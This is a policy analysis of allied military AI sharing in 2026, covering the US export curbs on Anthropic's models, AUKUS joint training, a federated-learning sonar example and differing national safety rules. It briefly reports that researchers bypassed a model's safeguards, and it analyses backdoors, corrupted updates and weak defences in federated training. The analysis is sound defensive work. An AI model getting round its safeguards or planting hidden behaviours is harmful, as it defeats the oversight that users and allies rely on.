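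Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the order as suspending access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The government's letter to Anthropic, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), itself required a licence for transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences, but the order took effect immediately, and the company shut both models down.

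Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. This is a fair objection to the order's urgency, although Anthropic is the company with the most to lose.

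The European Union secured an offer of access to Anthropic's Mythos in early June but lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source close to President Trump said Britain had "zero chance" of getting one. British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools they had built into their work. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the ban directly affected defence because drones and counter-drone systems now use the most capable models.

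Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he let Anthropic provide Mythos to named organisations and their foreign employees. Chatham House noted that all of these organisations were from the United States. When he withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a congressional committee that the June action had not gone through interagency review and had not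 needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. An ally therefore could not count on the Pentagon or State Department getting to object next time.

The legal basis for the order was uncertain. The Commerce Department had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown cited three advisory opinions to that effect. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or source code. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers. According to the essay, that possibility is probably not enough to make access an export, but access to the weights is much more likely to count.

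The United States probably has a stronger legal claim to control model weights than hosted access, but it has more practical power over hosted access. It can order a company to close an account within hours, whereas it can't easily retrieve weights that an ally already holds.

### The G7 and "trusted partners"

G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains, France, while the controls were in force. They discussed a "trusted partners" framework to give allies access to advanced American models, particularly for cyber security, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The talks did not settle the immediate dispute. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that European leaders' meeting with Trump and the AI companies did not cover the directive and was inconclusive.

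A list of trusted partners could replace improvised exemptions with rules that allies can plan around. The RUSI paper is more concerned with who sets the tiers, whether they publish their criteria, and what recourse is open to anyone the tiers disadvantage. Chatham House expects that such a list would also increase fears of a gap between the countries on it and those left off.

The AUKUS exemption is a working precedent for part of this idea, since it has written conditions and a process for vetting users. But it mainly governs whether an exporter may send something. A military ally that relies on a hosted model would also need a promise of continued access, with a notice period before anyone withdraws it. It is unclear whether the G7 leaders discussed such a promise.

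### What withholding the weights protects, and what it costs

There are good safety reasons not to share a powerful model's weights. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, and a recipient that holds the weights can remove safeguards by fine-tuning. A provider can also fix a hosted model for all users at once. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It could apply the filter for every Fable user, which it could not have done for copies running on other people's machines. The new filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so the service users regained behaved a little differently.

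A recipient without the weights depends on the provider both to run the model and to supply evidence of its safety. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release in June. But the institute was not given access to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations were, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. According to the RUSI article, outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, but the Mythos case suggests that allies can't assume they will get it.

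The right trade depends on the model. The hypothetical sonar classifier could do little harm outside its narrow task, but its theft would still be serious. Hosted access would be impractical because C's ships would often be out of contact. A and B might therefore give C the weights inside tamper-resistant hardware, so that C's testers could run as many recordings as they liked without being able to copy the weights. C could not examine or retrain the model on that hardware, so it might ask to do both at a secure site in A or B.

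American export law also complicates this compromise. The excluded list covers items with certain Pentagon-designed anti-tamper features unless those features are already installed in the equipment they protect. If A were the United States, it would be easier to ship C a finished unit with the anti-tamper features installed than to send them separately for C to install.

The table gives one plausible set of decisions for the invented example.

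| Item | Who decides | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's recordings | A | Keep them in A | They reveal where and how well A's navy listens |
| B's base model | B | Give A the weights, for this project only | A needs them for fine-tuning |
| The finished weights | A and B | Give C a locked copy | C must run the classifier out of contact |
| Test results and a description of the data | A and B | Release them to C | C needs to know which waters the classifier has never sampled |
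| C's record of false alarms and missed contacts | C | Share it with A and B, without exact positions | It shows where the classifier fails |

### The British "kill switch" debate

In Britain, the June episode intensified a debate about whether the United States holds a "kill switch", the power to disable technology that British forces depend on. Tinline (2026), in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that American technology is the most advanced but that using it weakens sovereignty. He believes Britain can develop its own AI without giving up its autonomy or its alliance with the United States.

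The British government and industry are moving in this direction. The government has a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, and a separate private effort aims to invest £1 billion in infrastructure. A coalition that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for what it calls Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Supporters can point out that Britain failed to get an exemption in June despite being one of America's closest allies.

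A University of Surrey paper on the June events is more cautious. It recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts, and that Britain be realistic about the AI capability a mid-sized country can afford. It also recommends continued spending on basic security, which still prevents many attacks. The RUSI article, though critical of American policy, likewise questions whether a push for sovereign models would bring real independence.

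A guarantee between governments would be stronger than a company's terms of service, but the United States would almost certainly want an exception for national security, the reason it gave in June. A sovereign model avoids this weakness only if the chips, software and later updates are also secure. For narrow military models, Britain can insist on holding the weights, the training code and enough expertise to keep a model running if its supplier withdraws, which is cheaper than competing at the frontier. It would still depend on others for the largest general-purpose models, so it would need a tested fallback for any task it gave those models.

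### Who owns the next version

AUKUS officials had recognised the ownership problem by 2024, when the partners were about to field a jointly developed algorithm that let their P-8 patrol aircraft process data from one another's sonobuoys. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official managing AUKUS work, acknowledged that several questions remained open, including who owns the data and development rights in jointly built technology and what happens if a country leaves a project, according to a report republished by the Australian Naval Institute. He said the three countries' armaments directors were meeting to work out a model for deeper cooperation.

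The public record since then contains only partial answers. Under the State Department's 2025 rule, American controls on passing a defence article to others still apply when an Authorized User makes the article from American technical data or services received under the exemption. If B were the United States and a company in C fine-tuned the invented classifier under the exemption, C would probably need American permission to give the new version to a fourth state, even if C had supplied all the new data.

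The signature project leaves part of the ownership question open until the partners begin developing payloads together. The governments may have answered Horowitz's questions privately, but it isn't clear that they have agreed on a general rule.

A jointly trained model makes such a rule hard to write, because no partner can point to its own part of the weights. B could identify the base model it supplied, but fine-tuning may have changed weights throughout it. The agreement between A, B and C would therefore have to assign rights over whole versions of the model. It should specify who may hold each version, who may retrain it and for what purpose, and whether the others must receive the result. For example, if C improves the classifier with recordings from its own shallow sea, A and B will want the improvement, but C may worry that the new weights reveal something about its patrols.

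The partners should also agree in advance on what happens if one of them leaves. If A left, it could demand the return of any recordings it had lent, but the classifier would keep what it had learned from them. B and C could train a new version without A's data, which would take time and probably make the classifier less accurate. Or A could let them keep the last version it had approved, with no right to retrain it. C would then have a classifier that no partner could switch off, but it would become less reliable as submarines changed.

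## Training a model together

Even if A, B and C agree on who owns each version of the classifier, they still have to decide how to train it. Suppose, in the invented example, that C has now made 10,000 recordings in its own warm, shallow sea, while A has 60,000 and B has 30,000. The three navies could pool the recordings in one place or pass the weights from navy to navy for further training. They could also use federated learning, in which each party keeps its data and sends only weight updates to be combined.

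### Pooling, passing on and averaging

To pool data, each partner sends its labelled recordings to one site. Engineers there convert the files to one format, translate the labels into one scheme, remove duplicates and train the model on everything at once. This method is the easiest to audit. If the classifier scores a recording badly, the engineers can listen to it, check its label, and retrain without one partner's data to see what changes. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019), whose authors included researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), noted that several problems, such as one partner having no examples of some category, largely disappear once the data are pooled. The drawback is that the host sees everything, while the other partners can audit only what the host shows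 them. Pooling is also impossible if A keeps its recordings at home.

The navies can train a model together without moving any recordings by passing the weights from one to the next. B sends its base model to A, A trains it on its own recordings and sends the new weights to C, and C trains it further. The weights may then go round again. Because the navies don't have to train at the same time, Verma and colleagues proposed a round-robin scheme, combined with averaging, for partners who cannot synchronise their work. If C has the weights from before and after A's training, it can test both versions to see what A changed. This is useful for auditing, but it also gives C a fairly direct view of what A's data taught the model. A learns nothing about C's training until the weights come back.

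Federated learning came from civilian work on mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without collecting it. With three navies, each round would go like this:

1. A central server sends the current weights to A, B and C.
2. Each navy trains the model on its own recordings, usually for several passes.
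3. Each sends its new weights back to the server.
4. The server averages the three sets and sends out the result for the next round.

Whoever runs the server sees every party's weights but not their recordings, and the other parties see only the combined result. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that participants still have to trust the server to some extent. In an alliance, the server's location is therefore a political question.

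All the parties also have to start from the same weights. McMahan's team averaged pairs of small models that read handwritten digits, each trained on 600 examples. The average performed badly when the two models had started from different random weights, but it had a clearly lower error than either model alone when they had started from the same ones. B's base model would give the three navies a common start, but C would need weights it could run and alter. B would have to release the base model to C or supply locked hardware that can also do the training.

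### The averaging rule, worked through

The server's average is a weighted one. It multiplies each party's weights by that party's share of the data and adds up the results. The three navies have 100,000 recordings between them, so the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

shared weights = (0.6 × A's weights) + (0.3 × B's weights) + (0.1 × C's weights)

The server applies this rule separately to every number in the model. The table shows invented values for one of those numbers, in a case where training on sounds from C's sea pushes it much higher than training on sounds from the deep ocean does.

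| Party | Recordings | Share | Value after local training | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 30,000 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| C | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| Shared model | 100,000 | 1.0 | | 0.54 |

C's recordings indicated a value of 1.20, but the shared model's value was 0.54, close to what A reached by itself. Weighting the navies equally would have given 0.70.

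The rule matches the goal of the training, which is to minimise the average error over all the recordings. Suppose a change to the model lowers the error on A's recordings by one point, raises it on C's by five, and makes no difference to B's. The average error would fall, because A's share of the recordings times its gain (0.6 × 1) is more than C's share times its loss (0.1 × 5). Errors in C's waters therefore count least in the training, although C will rely on the classifier there. The overall accuracy can also hide poor results for C. A classifier that correctly identifies 95% of A's and B's recordings but only 60% of C's has an overall accuracy of 91.5%.

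The three governments could agree on different shares. If C's share rose to a third, the classifier would probably improve in shallow water, but A could fairly object that it got worse in the ocean A patrols. Errors in C's small collection would also matter more. C could instead fine-tune the shared model on its own recordings afterwards, but it would then be using a version that A and B have never tested.

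Verma and colleagues tried two other remedies on a small illustrative problem, in which three sites measured the same electronic component under different conditions. Plain averaging gave a poor approximation of how the component behaved, but both remedies gave a reasonably good one. In the first, the sites exchanged a few samples. In the second, they worked out the range of conditions in which each site's model was valid and used a selector to pick the right model for each input. The selector needs inputs with measurable features that mark those ranges. For raw sonar recordings, C would have to choose a model by something like depth and water temperature. Exchanging samples works for any kind of data, so a few hundred recordings that C is willing to release could be very useful.

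The shares also depend on counts that outsiders can't check. A navy that records the same trawler 5,000 times gains as much influence as one that records 5,000 different ships.

### Where joint training goes wrong

Inconsistent labels can cause trouble before training starts. A's analysts might write "submarine" only after a second sensor has confirmed the contact, while B's analysts write it on strong suspicion. Verma and colleagues proposed software that translates each partner's labels into a common set. This works when two forces use different words for the same thing, but not when they use the same word on different evidence. A sign of the second problem is a classifier that looks accurate against one navy's labels and inaccurate against another's. An easy check is to have analysts from all three navies label the same releasable recordings and compare their answers.

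Verma's team also worked out when a partner gains from accepting others' data. Roughly, it gains if it ends up with more correctly labelled examples. Suppose 5% of C's 10,000 labels are wrong, and 10% of the 100,000 in the combined collection are wrong. Joining would raise C's correctly labelled examples from 9,500 to 90,000, so by this rule it should join. But nearly all the extra examples come from deep, cold water, which the rule doesn't take into account. For cases like this, the researchers also proposed measuring how much new data changes the model's decisions. Their system could also reject data from any partner whose trustworthiness score was too low, though it is hard to imagine anyone in NATO giving an ally such a score.

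#### Corrupted contributions

A faulty sensor or an intruder in one navy's training system can corrupt that navy's contribution. Plain averaging does not protect against this, because it is a linear combination of the updates, and *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that no linear combination can tolerate even one participant that sends arbitrary values. C's share of 0.1 limits its influence only if the numbers it sends are of ordinary size.

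Many defences compare the updates and discard or give less weight to any that differ too much from the rest. According to *FedSurrogate* (2026), such methods tend to fail when honest participants have different kinds of data, because honest variation then looks like an attack. One such method, FLAME, often flags honest participants in these conditions, and the random noise it adds lowers the model's accuracy. Another, Snowball, does well on handwritten digits but much worse on more complex images when many contributions are corrupt.

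This is a serious problem for the invented classifier. C's update would look abnormal because its sea is different from A's and B's, whose updates would resemble each other. A server running such a defence might discard C's update, the only one with any information about shallow water, and its engineers could easily believe that the defence had worked.

Other recent methods score each update on a clean set of test data, which the operator of the server usually assembles. *GuardFed* describes these methods as more resilient than purely statistical ones. But if A runs the server and tests on deep-ocean recordings, C's update will again look harmful. To avoid this, the test set has to include recordings from C's waters, so C has to release some or run that part of the test itself.

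Allies who can't agree on whose server to use might exchange model updates directly instead. *BackDFL* (2026) tested this arrangement against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only on particular inputs. Defences that worked with a central server did not work without one. Errors built up and spread from one participant to its neighbours, but average accuracy stayed acceptable, so an ally that checked only average accuracy would not have noticed them.

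Some of this literature overstates the danger. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) cites a re-evaluation in which several corruption attacks did much less damage under realistic conditions than earlier reports had suggested. This is only moderately reassuring for three navies, because one compromised navy would be a third of the participants. P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, still describe federated learning as vulnerable to degraded performance, theft of information and weaknesses in the combining step.

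#### Secrets in the updates

Allies that keep their recordings at home can still reveal some of what is in them through the model updates they send during training. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have reconstructed training examples from such updates. They began with single examples and have since moved on to large batches and to leakage that builds up over many rounds.

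*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* argues that many of these demonstrations relied on simplified models or idealised training rather than modern systems built for performance. Both points can be true. McMahan and colleagues observed that an update can never contain more information than the data it was computed from, and generally contains much less.

Even "much less" might be too much for A, because an adversary wouldn't need to recover a whole recording if it could work out what kind of sensor made it or where it was made. The server's operator would also see A's updates over many rounds, and a foreign intelligence service that stole them could study them for years.

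This failure doesn't show in the classifier's scores. To detect it, A would need to have its own team try to recover recordings from an update before sending it. A could add random noise to its updates, which would reduce both the leakage and the classifier's accuracy. Cryptographic methods can hide the individual updates so that the server receives only their sum, but the server then can't check each update for corruption. The three governments would have to decide whether leakage or corruption worries them more. Whatever they choose, the finished weights will still need their own security review.

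#### Lost skills

Fine-tuning can make a model lose some of its earlier skills, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Passing weights from ally to ally makes this more likely, because the last navy to train strongly influences the result and doesn't have the earlier data. In the invented example, C might raise detection in its own sea from 60% to 85% while detection on A's recordings falls from 95% to 80%, and C's tests would show only the improvement.

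The usual remedy is to mix some of the old data into the new training, which C can't do if A's recordings never leave A. C can instead send each new version back to A and B to test on their own recordings before anyone adopts it. This takes time, and the AUKUS partners have been trying to make retraining faster.

### What the AUKUS partners have tried

The AUKUS work grew out of a British-American project. In late 2022 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and Britain's Dstl took a joint "AI toolbox" to a military exercise, where troops could choose the AI tools that best suited a mission.

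Dstl then organised the trial at Upavon in April 2023. A mixed swarm of Australian, British and American systems detected and tracked military targets in real time, according to the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*. The vehicles on the ground included British Warriors and a former Eastern Bloc troop carrier. Forces News reported that the partners quickly updated their joint models to include new targets. According to The Independent, the retraining was also meant to improve performance against known targets.

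The official accounts of the trial give no detection rates. Rates for both groups of targets, before and after the retraining, would have shown whether progress on one aim set back the other. The accounts also leave out how the partners combined their contributions and who, if anyone, approved a retrained model before a drone used it. The Department of Defense does mention sharing AI together with "the underpinning data", which suggests that the partners pooled at least some of their data.

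A demonstration in South Australia followed in October 2023, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. The partners also tested robotic vehicles in a contested environment in a trial called TORVICE. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) quotes a British official who said the trial helped the partners understand how such systems operate under those conditions and make the systems more resilient. Testing for this is closer to a safety test than checking whether the equipment connects.

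#### Algorithms in sequence

In 2024 the partners ran several AI algorithms in sequence at Project Convergence, a large experiment hosted by the US Army, to support target detection and decisions. GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* describes one run. A British drone searched for opposing forces and adjusted its search as data came in. A second drone took detailed pictures to confirm what the first had found. A human "AI officer" in the operations centre checked the result and authorised an Australian drone to carry out a simulated strike.

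A sequence of algorithms needs testing as a whole, because errors accumulate across the stages. If one algorithm finds 90% of targets and the next confirms 90% of those, the sequence detects only 81%. The second stage may also reduce false alarms, which is a good reason to have it, but the public accounts don't report rates for detection or false alarms.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* reports that Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, said the partners could collect data, train, test and adapt to unexpected threats in the field in under 10 hours. That is impressive for the whole cycle, but it is the one number the trial produced. It would be more informative to know how many of those hours were spent on testing, and whether any retrained model failed.

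During the same exercise, a joint AI team retrained models and loaded them onto several countries' drones, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. Sablon told GPS World that the partners could now use any combination of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms across the three countries. This flexibility makes testing harder because three datasets, three models and three kinds of drone make 27 combinations, and a good result for one is weak evidence that the other 26 will work.

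Sablon also told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the coalition was stronger because it was "no longer just training" on American operational data. That is a benefit of joint training. How much the Australian and British data influences the models depends on how much of it there is and how the partners combine it, and the accounts include neither detail.

#### The sonobuoy algorithms

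The anti-submarine work is closest to regular use. Dstl (2023) announced in December that British algorithms had processed data on American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. The three defence ministers said that month that they would deploy common sonobuoy algorithms on the P-8A and other systems, according to MarineLink's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Agree to Bolster Security*.

In March 2025, the partners tested new versions of the algorithms against each other during the US Navy exercise Black Widow. Australia followed later that year, flying AI on one of its P-8As for the first time during Exercise Talisman Sabre, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). Wing Commander Kate Conroy, the air force's lead for responsible AI on the project, called the system "a helper, not a decider". The head of the naval side said the models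 let crews locate and identify adversaries faster than human operators could alone.

Black Widow is the most useful test in the public record, because comparing versions of a model can reveal whether one has lost a skill. The department did not report which version performed better, by how much or in what waters. Its claim about speed is also hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, since faster answers can also lead a crew to pursue the wrong contact sooner.

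Britain supplied algorithms for the 2023 flights, but its own aircraft still did not carry the jointly developed algorithms in June 2026. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Luke Pollard said that these "are planned to be flown on our P8 aircraft in the future". The Royal Australian Air Force also said that the algorithms were not yet on British Poseidons. Britain was meanwhile getting data and lessons from its partners' use of them. The delay lets Britain see how the algorithms perform in service before it relies on them, provided that the partners' data include the failures.

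#### A toolbox for regular use

The partners are now building a common AI toolbox to "rapidly train, re-train and share" models. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), another written answer, says the partners have tested early versions at the British Army's Warfighting Experiment. They are working under a project arrangement signed in 2024. The ministry told Parliament on 10 June that the arrangement's scope includes evaluating and improving the dependability of autonomous systems. So the arrangement may well contain unpublished rules on testing.

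The toolbox would be the natural place to enforce such rules. Software that trains and shares models could also block the sharing of any model without test results, or automatically record who trained it and on what data. The minister described the toolbox in terms of speed and sharing, and didn't say whether it does either.

Trials continued through 2026. In June, the Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that soldiers from the three countries had programmed drone swarms that picked out targets in woodland on Salisbury Plain, using what one Australian operator called "pretty simple AI software". In October, the partners tested crewed and autonomous vessels and other maritime systems off southern California (Singsit, 2026).

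### Britain and Ukraine's battlefield data

Britain has also joined a different kind of arrangement, in which one country holds the data and its partners use it on that country's systems. On 24 August 2026 Britain and Ukraine signed a partnership on military AI that gives Britain access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian defence ministry platform for training models.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a collection of 5 million annotated battlefield frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most of the frames come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, and the ministry keeps adding new ones. Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors collect the material, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*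 (2026).

Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect troops who are still fighting. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that British companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. This avoids much of the difficulty with pooling, because Ukraine can let an ally learn from its recordings while keeping them. Ukraine can presumably also log what each company does.

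The arrangement makes later audits harder for Britain. A company that finds a fault after leaving the platform can't look up the frames that might have caused it. It would have to ask Ukraine, and because the collection keeps growing, Ukraine would need to have saved the version the company used.

The Ukrainian ministry says that a system trained on the data detects 70% of enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. This is a rare published performance figure for military AI, but the ministry gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't explain how it counted the targets the system missed. The figure also measures performance in Ukraine, and Britain may want to use models trained there in other places.

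One of the pilot projects already combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors, which will protect a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors". Data from a war may be a poor guide to how a crowd moves outside an English base. A second project concerns low-power AI chips.

More sensitive uses could follow. According to *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026), a defence source said Britain was considering using the data to support decisions and identify targets. In September the British ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data, especially in technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation fails. In those conditions an operator is least able to correct a drone that has misidentified something.

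The entry rules mainly screen applicants, who must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there, and no sanctions against them. According to the law firm Asters, Ukraine's Resolution 310 of March 2026, which set up the scheme, also allows companies to use the platform to test models and assess their quality. That could be very valuable, because a British developer could test a model on real combat footage that was not used to train it.

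The political declaration behind the partnership covers co-developed models, "joint assurance", and secure routes for data and computing. The two countries also promise to respect each other's sovereignty over data, and they may extend the results to trusted allies if both agree. The declaration creates no legally binding obligations, and the UK Government said in August that further arrangements would follow within a few months. Those arrangements would have to settle what joint assurance means in practice, including whether Ukraine must report mislabelled data and whether Britain must report models that fail.

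Ukraine announced a partnership with Germany in April similar to the one it has with Britain, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. If a batch of Ukrainian frames were mislabeled, British and German models trained on it could share the same fault. If the two allies then compared their results, they would take the agreement as confirmation that the models were right.

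### Records for tracing a behaviour

To find such a fault, investigators must be able to trace a model's behaviour to the data or training that caused it. The original design of federated learning makes this harder. McMahan and colleagues wanted to protect the privacy of phone users, so they recommended that updates be short-lived and pointed out that the server doesn't need to know who sent them. Allies do need to know who sent each update so that they can trace a fault to its source.

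An early coalition study, *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019), looked at how contracts could govern shared data. In one scenario, the United States, Britain and an imaginary country each contributed a component model to a joint one. It would make sense for such a contract to require records. For the invented classifier, A, B and C would need at least the following records.

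| Record | Who keeps it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sources, sensors and labelling rules for each batch of recordings | The navy that made them, with a releasable summary for the others | Whether a category or type of water was missing |
| A frozen copy of the data used in each round | The same navy | Whether a particular recording or label caused the fault |
| Each party's weights in each round, with sender and date | A sealed archive under joint control | Whose contribution changed the behaviour |
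| The shares, the training code, and any updates that the server rejected | The operator of the server, with copies for all | Whether the fault arose when the server combined the updates |
| Every shared version, with test results for each navy's waters | All three | When the behaviour first appeared |

Each navy could also give the others a digital fingerprint of its frozen data, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. If the navy later shared the files, the others could confirm that they were the originals without having seen them before.

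Suppose version 14 of the classifier starts to miss a type of submarine that version 13 detected. The investigators would take the archived weights from that round and recompute the average three times, leaving out one navy each time. In the earlier table, leaving out C and rescaling the other two shares changes the number from 0.54 to about 0.47. They would then test each recomputed model on the missed recordings. If detection recovers only when they leave out B, then B searches its own frozen data for the cause, and the other navies never have to see that data.

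This works well for a fault that appears within one round. A fault that builds up over many rounds is harder to investigate because each navy's later training starts from weights that the others have already influenced. Investigators would have to rerun all those rounds with every navy's cooperation. The archive is also dangerous to keep because an adversary might recover secrets from the updates in it. The partners could encrypt it so that opening it requires keys from all three navies, but a navy that suspected its own data were at fault could then refuse to supply its key.

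## Reconciling different national safety standards

A, B and C could agree on every detail of training and still disagree about whether the invented classifier is ready for use at sea. Each government applies its own rules to its own forces, and these rules differ on how much testing a system needs, who must approve it and who may waive the requirements. The differences probably widened in 2026, when the United States began rewriting its rules to speed up adoption.

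### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's main rule on human control is an internal order, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It binds the department's staff and forces, but the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this does not require manual control of the weapon, but that people must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. The United States does not ban weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

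The directive requires realistic testing, including against an enemy trying to defeat the system. Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Exceptions include human-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

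The deputy secretary may waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so a weapon could skip the three approvals and still need its tests. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the system and the expected duration. The section does not require him to tell an ally that relies on the same system.

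The directive might not cover the hypothetical classifier, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. If A were the United States, a classifier that points out targets to the crew of an armed aircraft could count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs testing but no senior review. The same weights on an unarmed drone would fall outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that there is no settled definition. The definition an ally uses can determine whether a shared model goes through one country's full approval process and skips another's.

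Transfers abroad go through the Pentagon's existing procedures for technology security and foreign disclosure. The directive itself does not make a transfer depend on whether the recipient follows a similar standard of human judgment.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven leading projects, including one to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project's first demonstration to users was due within six months.

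Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", and that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its makers and users intend. The argument for this ranking is serious, since a force with an outdated model may lose people to an enemy with a better one. But Hegseth did not estimate either risk, and the balance surely depends on the system. A planning tool that makes an occasional mistake is much less dangerous than a weapon that does. Allies that share the model also bear some of the risk, although they took no part in the decision.

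He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". The office also has to report how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The strategy has no matching measure of failures or false alarms. If an ally's software depends on an American system, the commercial model inside that system could change every few months, with different weaknesses each time.

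A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive "non-statutory requirements", and Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the things that can block progress. Directive 3000.09 is non-statutory, so on a plain reading the board could waive the testing that the deputy secretary's waiver leaves in place. It is also unclear whether Congress would be notified, because the notification law covers waivers "under" the directive, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the board acts under the January strategy instead.

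Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This wording is hard to share among allies because they are bound by different treaties. Britain, Canada, Australia and France have joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, while the United States has not. Using a model to help plan a minefield could therefore be lawful for American forces but unlawful for the British officers working beside them. An ally that gets a model through an American contract would have to add its own limits.

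Parts of the strategy could help allies. Hegseth wants systems built from modules that another company can replace without the original contractor, which would make it easier for a partner to add its own controls. He also wants offices within the department to accept one another's security authorisations quickly. But he authorises the AI office to release any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses a request from that office must justify the refusal within seven days. An ally that lent the Pentagon sonar recordings would want written terms on who else in the department may use them.

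Hegseth mentions allies in one sentence, promising to "leverage the access, capabilities, investments, and insights of America's allies and partners". He doesn't address what happens if an ally's rules require a slower process than his.

### What NSPM-11 adds

President Trump followed the strategy on 5 June with an order to all national security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It binds the agencies but gives outsiders no rights enforceable in court. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, commanders remain accountable for lawful use, and officials have 120 days to submit standard TEVV methods for review. If they publish those methods, allies could compare them with their own.

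Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify Congress of any change within 30 days. With annual revisions, allies need to record which version of the directive an American approval relied on.

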